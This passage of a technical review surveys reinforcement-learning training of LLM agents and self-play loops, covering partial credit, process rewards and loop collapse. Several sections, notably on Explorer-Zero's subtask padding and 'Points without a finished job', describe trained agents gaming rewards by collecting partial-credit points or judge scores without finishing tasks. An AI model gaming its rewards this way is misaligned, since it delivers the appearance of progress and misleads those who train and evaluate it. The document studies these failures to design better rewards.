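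Many of the tasks are also small. *LongZero* (2026) notes that loops such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero produce problems that fit into a short text. If a task also needs a long set of documents, the proposer has to write them all and keep them consistent with the question and answer.

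## Long tasks and credit for partial progress (June 2025 to October 2026)

Reproducing a machine-learning paper can take an agent more than 12 hours and hundreds of commands, and the attempt may produce only one score to learn from. GRPO applies that score to the whole attempt, so a failure penalizes the sound commands along with the mistake that caused it. On short tasks, these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many attempts. A long task involves more actions, and there are usually fewer attempts to learn from because each one takes so much time and compute.

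In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that sometimes made 300 or more tool calls on a single terminal task. One batch of attempts used hundreds of hours of sandbox time. Mehta and colleagues report that even on Surge AI's office tasks, successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 tool calls and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how quickly the training signal from a final score weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has T steps, each step is right with probability q, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The expected number of right steps is T × q, and the chance of success is q^T. If training raises q slightly, the expected number of right steps rises T times as much as q, and the chance of success rises T × q^(T−1) times as much. The signal from the final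 score is therefore q^(T−1) times as strong as the signal from checking each step. With q = 0.95, that is 63% for a task of 10 steps, 14% for 40 steps and about 1/27,000 for 200 steps. Real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, so their signal should weaken more slowly.

### When every attempt fails

A group of attempts with identical scores gives GRPO no signal. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

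p^G + (1 − p)^G

For hard tasks, nearly all of this comes from the second term, the chance that every attempt fails:

| Chance of success | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | Attempts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% | 149 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 299 |

Halving the chance of success roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. At 12 hours each, 149 attempts at a single task would take 1,788 hours of running time.

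The failed attempts may still differ. As *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out, an unsuccessful final state can contain finished subtasks and useful work. A grader that counts these can separate an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, calculate how much this helps. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but each completes 0, 1 or 2 subtasks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that all eight complete the same number is

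0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%, compared with 100% under a pass-or-fail score. The benefit depends on how widely the failures are spread. If 95% of attempts get stuck before the first subtask, at least 66% of these groups still give no signal.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also turns small differences in reward into large advantages. If eight attempts all fail the task, but four complete no subtasks, two complete one and two complete two, the advantages are −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. The best failures are reinforced almost as strongly as the successes in the kernS example (+1.73), however far they were from finishing.

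### Hints after failure

An agent can also learn from a task it can't solve alone if it is given help. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 817 software tasks. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct first attempted each task on its own. If its patch failed the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could see the correct patch, wrote a hint that suggested a plan, explained the error and named the file to change. Qwen then tried again with the hint, and direct preference optimisation made the successful attempts more likely relative to failed attempts made without hints. Qwen got no hints during evaluation.

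Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. The same procedure without hints reached 19.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts reached 20.8%, so most of the gain didn't come from the hints. The 2.6-point gap between the versions with and without hints is smaller than the paper's margin of error, about 3.6 points either way. With 32 tries per task, the gap was somewhat wider, at 38.4% against 34.2%.

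The hints had a small effect because they turned few failed attempts into successes, raising the average number of successes from 138 to 165 out of 817. The training data also included attempts by Claude, so some of the overall gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Golubev and colleagues later trained the same Qwen model to reach 39% without hints, using about nine times as many tasks.

Hints can also hurt performance. When Da and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on hinted attempts, it scored 16.8%, four points lower than when they used unhinted attempts. They suspect the model overfitted to the prompt containing the hint. STaR also gave its model hints but deleted them before training.

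### Checks on every step

Yuan and colleagues instead scored every action. They used three games in which a program can tell whether a move is right:

- In Sudoku, the program compares each digit with the puzzle's only solution.
- In Minesweeper, it lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. It approves opening a cell with the lowest chance of holding a mine, or flagging one that certainly does.
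- In tic-tac-toe, it runs 10,000 simulations and approves the move with the highest estimated value.

An approved move earns a reward of 1, and any other move earns 0. The algorithm compares each reward with those of other attempts at the same turn, so a good move can gain credit even if the agent loses the game. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared the method with two alternatives. One rewarded only the final result, and the other estimated the value of each position by having the model play on from it 100 times.

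| Training | Sudoku puzzles solved | Minesweeper boards solved | Tic-tac-toe, moving second (best possible is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 0.8% | −0.35 |
| Final result only | 48.4% | 3.9% | −0.21 |
| Estimated value of each step | 34.7% | 2.3% | −0.20 |
| Exact check of each step | 56.3% | 10.4% | −0.11 |

Exact checks worked best in every game, but noisy estimates did worse than rewarding only the final result on Sudoku and Minesweeper. Training with a bad checker made the model worse. When the tic-tac-toe check used only 100 simulations per move, the trained model scored −0.52, lower than before training, and its average on seven general reasoning benchmarks fell from 60.9 to 58.5. With good checks, that average rose to between 62.2 and 62.6, depending on the game, a small but real transfer to general reasoning.

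For each of these games, an existing algorithm can compute a good move, so the agent is in effect learning to copy a solver. But no program can determine whether opening a particular file was the right seventh step in repairing kernS.

Redistributing the final score takes fewer resources than adding checks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, in a proportion that depends on the probability the model assigned to its own response. It reports the highest average success among the methods it compared on a household game and a shopping website. But if every attempt fails, there is no difference in score to redistribute.

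### Counting the criteria met

For most work, it is easier to check several results at the end than every action along the way. Each task in *T1* has a program that reports the outcome of every test separately, and the reward is the number of tests passed. Yang and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Their first run used a pass-or-fail reward and never did better than the fine-tuned model it started from. Rewarding the number of tests passed instead, reinforcement learning raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%.

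The count may be only part of the reason training succeeded. The researchers describe one pool of 14,601 tasks whose graders could report only pass or fail, and a different pool of 15,000 for the later runs. If the first run used the pass/fail pool, the tasks changed along with the reward. The successful recipe also fixed several technical faults that destabilise training on long attempts. It made only one attempt per task, so it had no groups of attempts to compare, and it used a second network to predict the score, as PPO does.

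Mehta and colleagues measure more directly how much signal partial credit adds. Their grader returns the share of criteria met. When they ran four attempts at each task, only 16.8% of tasks had at least one complete success, while 82.7% had at least one attempt with a reward above zero.

The second figure overstates the benefit, because this reward also set a minimum score based on effort. Attempts that met fewer than half the criteria got 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that met three of ten criteria and one that met none would both score 0.40 if they earned full credit for effort. The minimum could thus raise a reward above zero without distinguishing between attempts that made different amounts of progress, which is the purpose of partial credit. The researchers didn't train a version without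 this minimum.

### Attempts that run for hours

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce research papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, without access to the original code. A judge model grades the result against a tree of criteria. People wrote the criteria for PaperBench, the benchmark used for testing, while an agent wrote those for the training tasks after studying each paper and its official code.

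A full attempt is too long for the model to read at once and can run for over 12 hours. To make the attempts fit, the researchers cut thousands of successful ones by Claude 4.5 Sonnet into overlapping pieces and fine-tuned the model on them. Each piece begins with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, so the model always sees what it is meant to reproduce. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers limited attempts to two hours, then four, then six.

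| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning on Claude's attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The time limits work only because the judge gives partial credit. Nearly every attempt stopped after two hours would score zero under a pass-or-fail grader.

More than 70% of the improvement came from imitating Claude, which scored 69.8. Fine-tuning also lengthened the agent's average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The later gains may come from the longer time limits or from more training, since Liu and colleagues report no run that kept the two-hour limit. Reinforcement learning transferred weakly to shorter software tasks, raising the SWE-bench Verified score from 60.8% to 62.8%.

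*AgentGym-RL* offers better evidence for starting with a low turn limit. On a search task, a limit of ten turns from the beginning led the agent to repeat itself and often made training collapse. A limit of five was stable but constrained the agent's performance. Raising the limit in stages gave the best final performance.

### How Explorer-Zero makes its own checkpoints

All these graders need somebody to decide what counts as progress. In Explorer-Zero, built by Liu and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Qualcomm, the model that writes the task also records the checkpoints, by doing the task first:

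1. The proposer enters an environment without a task and tries things out to learn what is possible there.
2. It declares a candidate task and carries it out. When it completes a meaningful part, it can label that part as a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment as a checkpoint.
3. When it has finished, it writes the final instruction, and the system saves the end state as the target.
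4. A filter rejects the task if there is no proper instruction, if two subtasks are redundant, or if the instruction names an object or application that the proposer never used.
5. The environment returns to its starting state. The solver gets only the instruction and makes several attempts.
6. The system compares the states that the solver passes through with the checkpoints, in any order, and its last state with the target.

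In one run, the proposer explored a Spotify account and found 16 library songs that were not in any playlist. It declared the task of collecting them in a new playlist called "Missing in Action", then created the playlist, added the songs and checked the result. It recorded one subtask for creating the playlist and one for adding the songs.

The proposer has already completed each task, so the tasks are feasible, and no model has to write a checker or judge an attempt. The solver's reward is

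1 if the last state matches the target, otherwise checkpoints reached ÷ number of checkpoints

A task without checkpoints pays nothing for a failure. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3 × number of subtasks + 0.3 × number of different kinds of action

where s is the share of eight solver attempts that reach the target. The first part peaks at an even split. But four subtasks add 1.2, so a task that the solver never completes could outscore a perfectly pitched one without subtasks. This gives the proposer a reason to pad its tasks.

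The researchers looked for padding on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email, shopping and music. They traced which of the proposer's steps contributed to the final result and found that the share was larger when subtasks earned a reward. The filter still missed some padding. In one Spotify task, the proposer recorded logging in as a subtask, which its instructions forbid.

State comparison also has limits. On AppWorld, the system compares only the applications that the proposer changed and that the instruction names. A solver that created the right playlist but also deleted somebody's emails would apparently get full marks, whereas LOGIGEN compares whole databases and would fail it. State comparison also needs an environment that can be reset and recorded, so it can't be used on the live web.

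### Results and ablations

Liu and colleagues trained the proposer and the solver in turn for four cycles. They tested the solver on AppWorld and on two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The comparisons included R-Zero, adapted to treat the most common end state as correct, and Self-Challenging Agents, whose task writer doesn't learn. The scores are the percentage of benchmark tasks completed, with no partial credit:

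| Training | ALFWorld (4B model) | ScienceWorld (4B model) | AppWorld (30B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

On AppWorld, self-written tasks gave 92% of the improvement that human-written ones did. The gap of three points is about the size of the variation between test runs. AppWorld's designers spent five months producing their data. Explorer-Zero still trains inside the applications they built, so it replaces only part of that work.

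The last row suggests that self-play and human-written tasks teach partly different things. But that version trained for 200 steps of self-play in addition to 150 steps on human-written tasks, so the extra training may explain some of its lead.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gains come from:

| Version | ALFWorld (seen rooms) | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes a task without exploring | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
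| Proposer explores and completes its task | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| The same, with subtasks | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Without exploration, the ScienceWorld model ended below its starting score. Adding subtasks then raised scores by 14 to 19 points in each environment. On AppWorld, the gain came mostly on the most complex tasks, as one would expect if partial credit matters most where full success is rare. By the end of training, about 22% of solver attempts received no reward with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

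These numbers don't show how much of the gain comes from partial credit, because adding subtasks also changes the tasks that the proposer writes. Separating the two effects would require training on the same tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. The tasks also have at most 40 turns, which is short compared with *KLong*'s.

### Points without a finished job

An agent that earns points for parts of a job may learn to collect the points and leave the job unfinished. Larger jobs offer more chances to do this. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that the gap between a coding agent's score on visible checks and how well its software works grows with the size of the program. An agent can write parts that each pass their own check without building the structure that makes them work together.

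Explorer-Zero's reward can give full credit for an unfinished task. One of its ALFWorld tasks was to cool a plate and put it in a cabinet, with a single checkpoint for cooling the plate. A solver that cools the plate and stops has reached every checkpoint, so it earns 1, the same as if it had finished. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failure with every subtask complete scores the same as a success. Counting completion of the whole task as another checkpoint would fix this, since the solver would then earn one-half for only cooling the plate.

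There is a known way to pay for progress without changing which behaviour is best. It dates from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, that estimates how close it is to the goal, and pay the agent for each change in it. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the bonus for one step is

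Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the bonuses add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The theorem requires every end state to have a potential of zero, so the total is −Φ(first state). This total is the same for every attempt at the task, regardless of how well Φ measures progress.

Suppose the plate task has a potential of 0 at the start and 0.5 once the plate is cold. The agent gains 0.5 for cooling the plate and loses that 0.5 when the attempt ends. Its total reward is 0 if it only cools the plate and 1 if it completes the task.

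This protection also makes the bonuses ineffective in GRPO when training uses one total score per attempt, as GRPO usually does. The bonuses add the same constant to every attempt, and the algorithm removes it when it subtracts the mean, so a group of eight failures still gives no signal. Potentials can help methods that credit each step separately, but partial credit that distinguishes failed attempts by their total scores cannot keep the theorem's guarantee.

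The effect of partial credit depends on how reliable the agent already is. Suppose one approach finishes a job 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while another never finishes but always completes half the subtasks. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the first approach scores higher on average, 0.3 to 0. With partial credit, the second does, 0.5 to 0.3. An agent that could finish every time would score 1 under either reward, so it would have no reason to settle for half the subtasks.

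*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that rewarding a milestone only once stops an agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly, although the bonus can still change which attempts score best. A bonus at every step is riskier because the agent may collect more reward by delaying the finish. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the 1999 theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but its experiments reward only the final result.

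Agents have exploited partial credit in practice. Mehta and colleagues first rewarded the opening sections of an attempt, but stopped when the agent learned to do well on those sections instead of finishing the task. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a judge to look up evidence with tools, rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The judge searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of correctness, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. The condition prevents the judge from being rewarded for tool use on failed attempts, but it also means the tool-use reward can't help when every attempt in a group fails.

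In Explorer-Zero, the solver evidently did more than collect checkpoint rewards, since subtasks raised its benchmark scores, which count only completed tasks. Each checkpoint gives a reward only once, for a state the agent has reached. An agent can more easily earn rewards from a judge that scores how sensible each step looks.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a judge of that kind on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates with a score for the finished edit, and in some runs added a second model's score for every turn. At first the turn scores improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and produced worse edits.

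The researchers then trained an agent with the turn scores for the first 20 updates and reduced their weight to zero over the next ten. It had the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for an agent trained only on the finished edits. Its largest gain was on the longest tasks, adding sound and transitions to a rough cut, where it scored 0.293 instead of 0.201. An agent trained with the turn scores throughout scored 0.239 on those tasks, but did worse on the three shorter types than the agent trained only on the finished edits. The test set had only 26 of the longest tasks, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests using partial credit to get an agent started and withdrawing it once the agent can finish often enough to learn from the result.

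## Self-training loops over many rounds (2026)

Most self-training experiments stop after a few rounds. R-Zero ran for three and Explorer-Zero for four, too few to tell whether a loop keeps improving, levels off or gets worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged, and that scores in R-Zero and the search system Dr. Zero peaked early and then fell. In 2026, several groups ran loops for longer or had an outside model check what the loops were teaching.

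### Theorems that grow needlessly complex

The longest run was in mathematics. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They collected 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and tried to get the model to prove as many as possible. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in three roles. One round works as follows:

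1. For every target that is still unsolved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third copy, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. Training makes the solver's correct proofs more likely, leaving out theorems that it proved more than half the time.
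5. The proposer earns the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score.

As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty score is 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt failed. It is also 0 for the easiest 30% of each round's theorems. The Guide's score is

relevance (0 to 5) + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

where complexity runs from 0 to 4 and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains assumptions that the proof doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts and the Guide rates its relevance at 4. If the theorem is clean, the proposer earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If its conclusion strings together several unrelated alternatives, the proposer earns nothing.

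Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the Guide. After about four million attempts, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. But over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them, so extra alternatives presumably make a theorem confusing without making it impossible to prove. The solver solved fewer targets than it did with the Guide, even though it had more theorems to practise on.

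With the Guide, the system kept improving for 200 rounds. A target counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so the number solved can only rise. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate where it would level off, and the estimate was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The results on the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved are more informative. Self-play solved almost 10% of them, but self-play made twice as many attempts in total.

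The Guide contributed only a small part of this. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and these estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. Without the targets or the Guide, the proposer wrote many hard theorems but gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed proposer gave some improvement until the solver had mastered the kind of theorem that proposer wrote.

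People chose the targets and tuned the Guide's instructions. They read theorems from a long trial run, looked for flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. The penalty for piling up alternatives evidently came from this process. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a human standard steadily for 200 rounds, but not that it could work out the standard itself. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems would need a Guide that also learns.

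### Questions that repeat themselves

R-Zero's questions decayed in a different way. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

R-Zero penalizes questions only for being worded like others in the same batch. The proposer can therefore avoid the penalty by repeating questions from earlier rounds or by reusing a calculation in a new story, such as one about cars and wheels instead of chickens and rabbits. GPT-4o compared each new question with its closest predecessors and classified 71% as repeats early in the run and 84% by the end, while R-Zero's own measure of repetition fell.

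R-Diverse keeps a memory of every usable question from earlier rounds. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, so that two stories about the same calculation produce nearly the same code. The proposer receives a penalty if its question is too close to any earlier one, or to the earlier questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, the average score rose in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory-based penalty and 50.5 without the code comparison.

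GPT-4o still counted more than half of R-Diverse's questions as repeats, so a loop can evidently improve a model even when its questions aren't very original. It is also unclear how to apply the method outside mathematics, because few tasks can be expressed as a short function.

Liu and colleagues offer a definition of what repeated questions lack. For a body of data X, take the model P that minimises

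length of P + average of log(1 ÷ P(X))

The length of the best P measures the reusable patterns in the data, which Liu and colleagues call learnable information, and the other term measures what remains unpredictable. A thousand versions of one puzzle share a single pattern, so P stays short, while random strings have no pattern and are entirely unpredictable. Since P must fit within the learner's size and computing budget, data that a large model can learn from may look random to a small one. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if its learnable information grows each round, and that adjusting rewards cannot guarantee this growth. They recommend bringing in outside material, increasing the model's capacity over time, and improving the proposer and grader along with the solver. This is more an argument than a finding, but it fits the theorem experiments, in which new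 theorems helped only when they were guided by targets that people supplied.

### Seven ways to run the same loop

Lean accepts a proof only if it is correct, but many environments offer no such guarantee. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when unsound tasks enter the training data. They used Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. Their admission filter, much like Absolute Zero's, accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

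Pu and colleagues switched this filter on and off and also varied the rewards. The solver earned its reward either for matching Python's real output or for agreeing with itself, in which case an answer's reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured either against the real output or against the output that the proposer had claimed. To rule out quirks of Python, they repeated everything in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which each expression has exactly one whole number as its value. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the final accuracies were:

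| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Proposer's claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
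| Untrained model | | | 14% | 53% |

Every combination of rewards worked when the filter was on, even those in which the solver's reward never used the real output. Without the filter, every Python run ended up performing far worse than the untrained model.

The unfiltered runs failed for different reasons. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, nothing tied the shared answer to the truth. Within about 200 steps, the attempts agreed almost perfectly, but nearly all of them were wrong. Pu and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so these earned higher rewards than clean ones.

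When the solver's reward came from the real output, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output changes from run to run, for example because it depends on how Python orders a set. The "correct" answer to such a task depends partly on chance, so even a good prediction can get no reward. The tiny language excludes such programs by design, but without the filter, solvers rewarded for the real output still learned little there and stayed close to their starting score. The test had 150 expressions, so differences of a few points mean little.

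Among the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the one whose proposer had access to the real output surprisingly collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, which let the solver's attempts settle sooner on a common answer, whether right or wrong. The proposer's reward may also have contributed. As the paper describes it, the proposer gets the maximum reward when the solver is always wrong, so a proposer that has access to the real output is rewarded for every task on which the solver has settled on a wrong answer. In the tiny language, however, the run whose proposer had this access ended higher, at 38% against 18%.

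### A filter that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through at random. These runs used agreement as the solver's reward and the proposer's claims as its reference:

| Rejected programs let through | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

A leak of 5% barely changed the test score, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The damage was therefore visible in the training data long before it appeared in the test score. It took even longer to appear in a broader average over several kinds of test. At a leak of 40%, that average was still slightly above its starting value, even though the model could no longer do the exercise it was training on.

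The size of a leak also differs from the share of bad tasks in the data. If a fraction v of proposals are sound and the filter lets through a fraction ε of the rest, bad tasks make up

ε(1 − v) ÷ (v + ε(1 − v))

of what it admits. With ε at 5%, that is about 5% of the data if half the proposals are sound, but 31% if only a tenth are. A filter with a constant error rate thus protects a loop less as its proposer gets worse.

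To test whether a small leak is harmless later in training, Pu and colleagues trained with a perfect filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unleaked run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the unleaked run. This gap is hard to reconcile with the small effect of a 5% leak from the start, and may partly reflect variation between runs.

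Even with a perfect filter, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while the solver practised on stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data, mainly because few were at a useful level of difficulty. Pu and colleagues recommend keeping the filter strict and adding tasks from outside from time to time.

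### Agreement on wrong answers

Dr. Zero trains on questions about documents, such as biographies, whose answers can't be verified by running a program twice. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, the solver learns to give that answer, and the solver's results on new questions set the proposer's reward. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) saved the source document, the proposer's answer and five of the solver's answers at each of 129 training steps. After training ended, GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document, with supporting evidence, and marked the saved answers against it. It left about 14% of cases undecided. Its verdicts were never used in training, so neither the proposer nor the solver could learn to exploit them.

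Chen and colleagues looked for false agreement, in which the proposer and the solver give the same wrong answer. In the first round, this made up 0.4% of the compared pairs for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. By the third round it had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. The opposite error is lost credit, in which the solver is right but the proposer's answer is wrong. The two errors determine how far the loop's own measure of success is off:

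agreement − the solver's true accuracy = false agreement − lost credit

For the larger model in the third round, the solver agreed with the proposer on 75.2% of pairs and was right on 68.9%, a difference of 6.3 points (8.8 − 2.5).

The errors spread because the proposer begins to be rewarded for questions with wrong answers. Dr. Zero's proposer receives a reward of (5 − k) ÷ 4 if k of the solver's five answers match its own, and nothing if k is 0 or 5. Suppose the proposer misreads a date in a document. A solver that has not trained on this error will match the wrong date in none of its five attempts, so the proposer receives nothing. Once the solver has trained on other questions with the same error, it may match once, and the proposer receives the full reward of 1, just as it would for a hard question that the solver is starting to learn to answer.

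Chen and colleagues stopped this by changing who scores the questions. They split the source documents into two groups and trained an extra solver on each. A question from one group gets its score from the solver trained on the other, which has never practised on answers drawn from that document. The main solver still trains on everything. They call the method CrossFit, and after three rounds the results were:

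| | 4B, ordinary loop | 4B, CrossFit | 9B, ordinary loop | 9B, CrossFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's answers correct | 74.7% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 85.1% |
| Solver's answers correct | 66.9% | 68.6% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Agreement | 71.0% | 67.9% | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| False agreement | 6.1% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Average on seven search benchmarks | 40.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 51.2% |

The untrained models averaged 38.4% and 40.9% on the benchmarks, so the ordinary loop had improved them very little. CrossFit's gain is surprisingly large, given that it changes only the proposer's reward. Better questions probably explain much of the gain, since the proposer's own answers became much more accurate.

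A control experiment supports the idea that the documents matter. Chen and colleagues scored the same 3,000 saved questions with different solvers, changing nothing else. With the ordinary solver, the false agreement rate was 5.8% for the smaller model and 7.3% for the larger one. Splitting the questions at random, so that both groups could contain questions from the same document, lowered the rates only to 5.0% and 6.2%. Splitting them by document lowered the rates to 0.4% and 0.1%.

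CrossFit can't remove mistakes that both extra solvers learned before the loop began, or that appear in several documents. It also used 72% to 79% more compute, although halving the extra solvers' training worked almost as well in the control experiment. The audit depends on an AI judge, and nobody measured its errors against human readers.

### Labels that decay with practice

A similar decline occurs when a majority vote supplies the answers. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tracked the accuracy of these pseudo-labels on mathematics questions against human-verified reference answers. With a basic filter that kept questions of medium difficulty, accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Harder questions may explain some of this fall, but their own system, DiagEvo, did better on the same fifth-round questions.

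DiagEvo records why the solver fails. A separate model compares an attempt that missed the majority answer with one that matched it, and notes the first difference in reasoning. For example, solving log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 gives two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller one. If an attempt kept both, the solver didn't check the conditions of the original equation. The proposer then writes new questions that require the same check, until the solver's answers to them become consistent. Training with these records raised pseudo-label accuracy on the fifth-round questions from 65% to 72%.

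A stricter filter, which also requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, raised it to 75%. If six of twelve attempts give one answer and four give another, the ratio is 1.5 and the system drops the question, but a split of 6 to 3 passes.

These changes delayed the decline without preventing it. With the stricter filter but no memory, Qwen3-8B-Base peaked at 69.5% on mathematics in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. With both, it peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and fell to 71.4%. The loop used no labelled answers, but Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to pick the best version of each model, and they report results for that version.

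### Collapse with a sound grader

A model can also get worse when its tasks and grader are fine. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on existing programming problems, with no proposer or pseudo-labels. A program ran each solution and returned a reward of 1 or 0. Lin used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, and applied the raw rewards without comparing them within a group. The model's score rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200.

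This was a single run, but shorter runs with other random seeds and a smaller model showed a similar, smaller rise and fall. Lin thinks the early updates strengthen useful habits the model already has, while further updates narrow it to a few brittle patterns and overwrite its broader programming skill. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't help. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, the models with a fixed penalty peaked at 94% or more but finished at 7%, 10% and 8%.

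Going back to an earlier version worked better. Lin continued training for 20 steps from three points along the original run:

| Starting point | Score at the start | Score at the end | Average over the 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50, the peak | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150 | 41% | 0% | 24% |

The end scores suggest that the model could recover from step 100 but not from step 150, though they exaggerate the contrast. The averages differ much less, which means that scores fluctuated from step to step.

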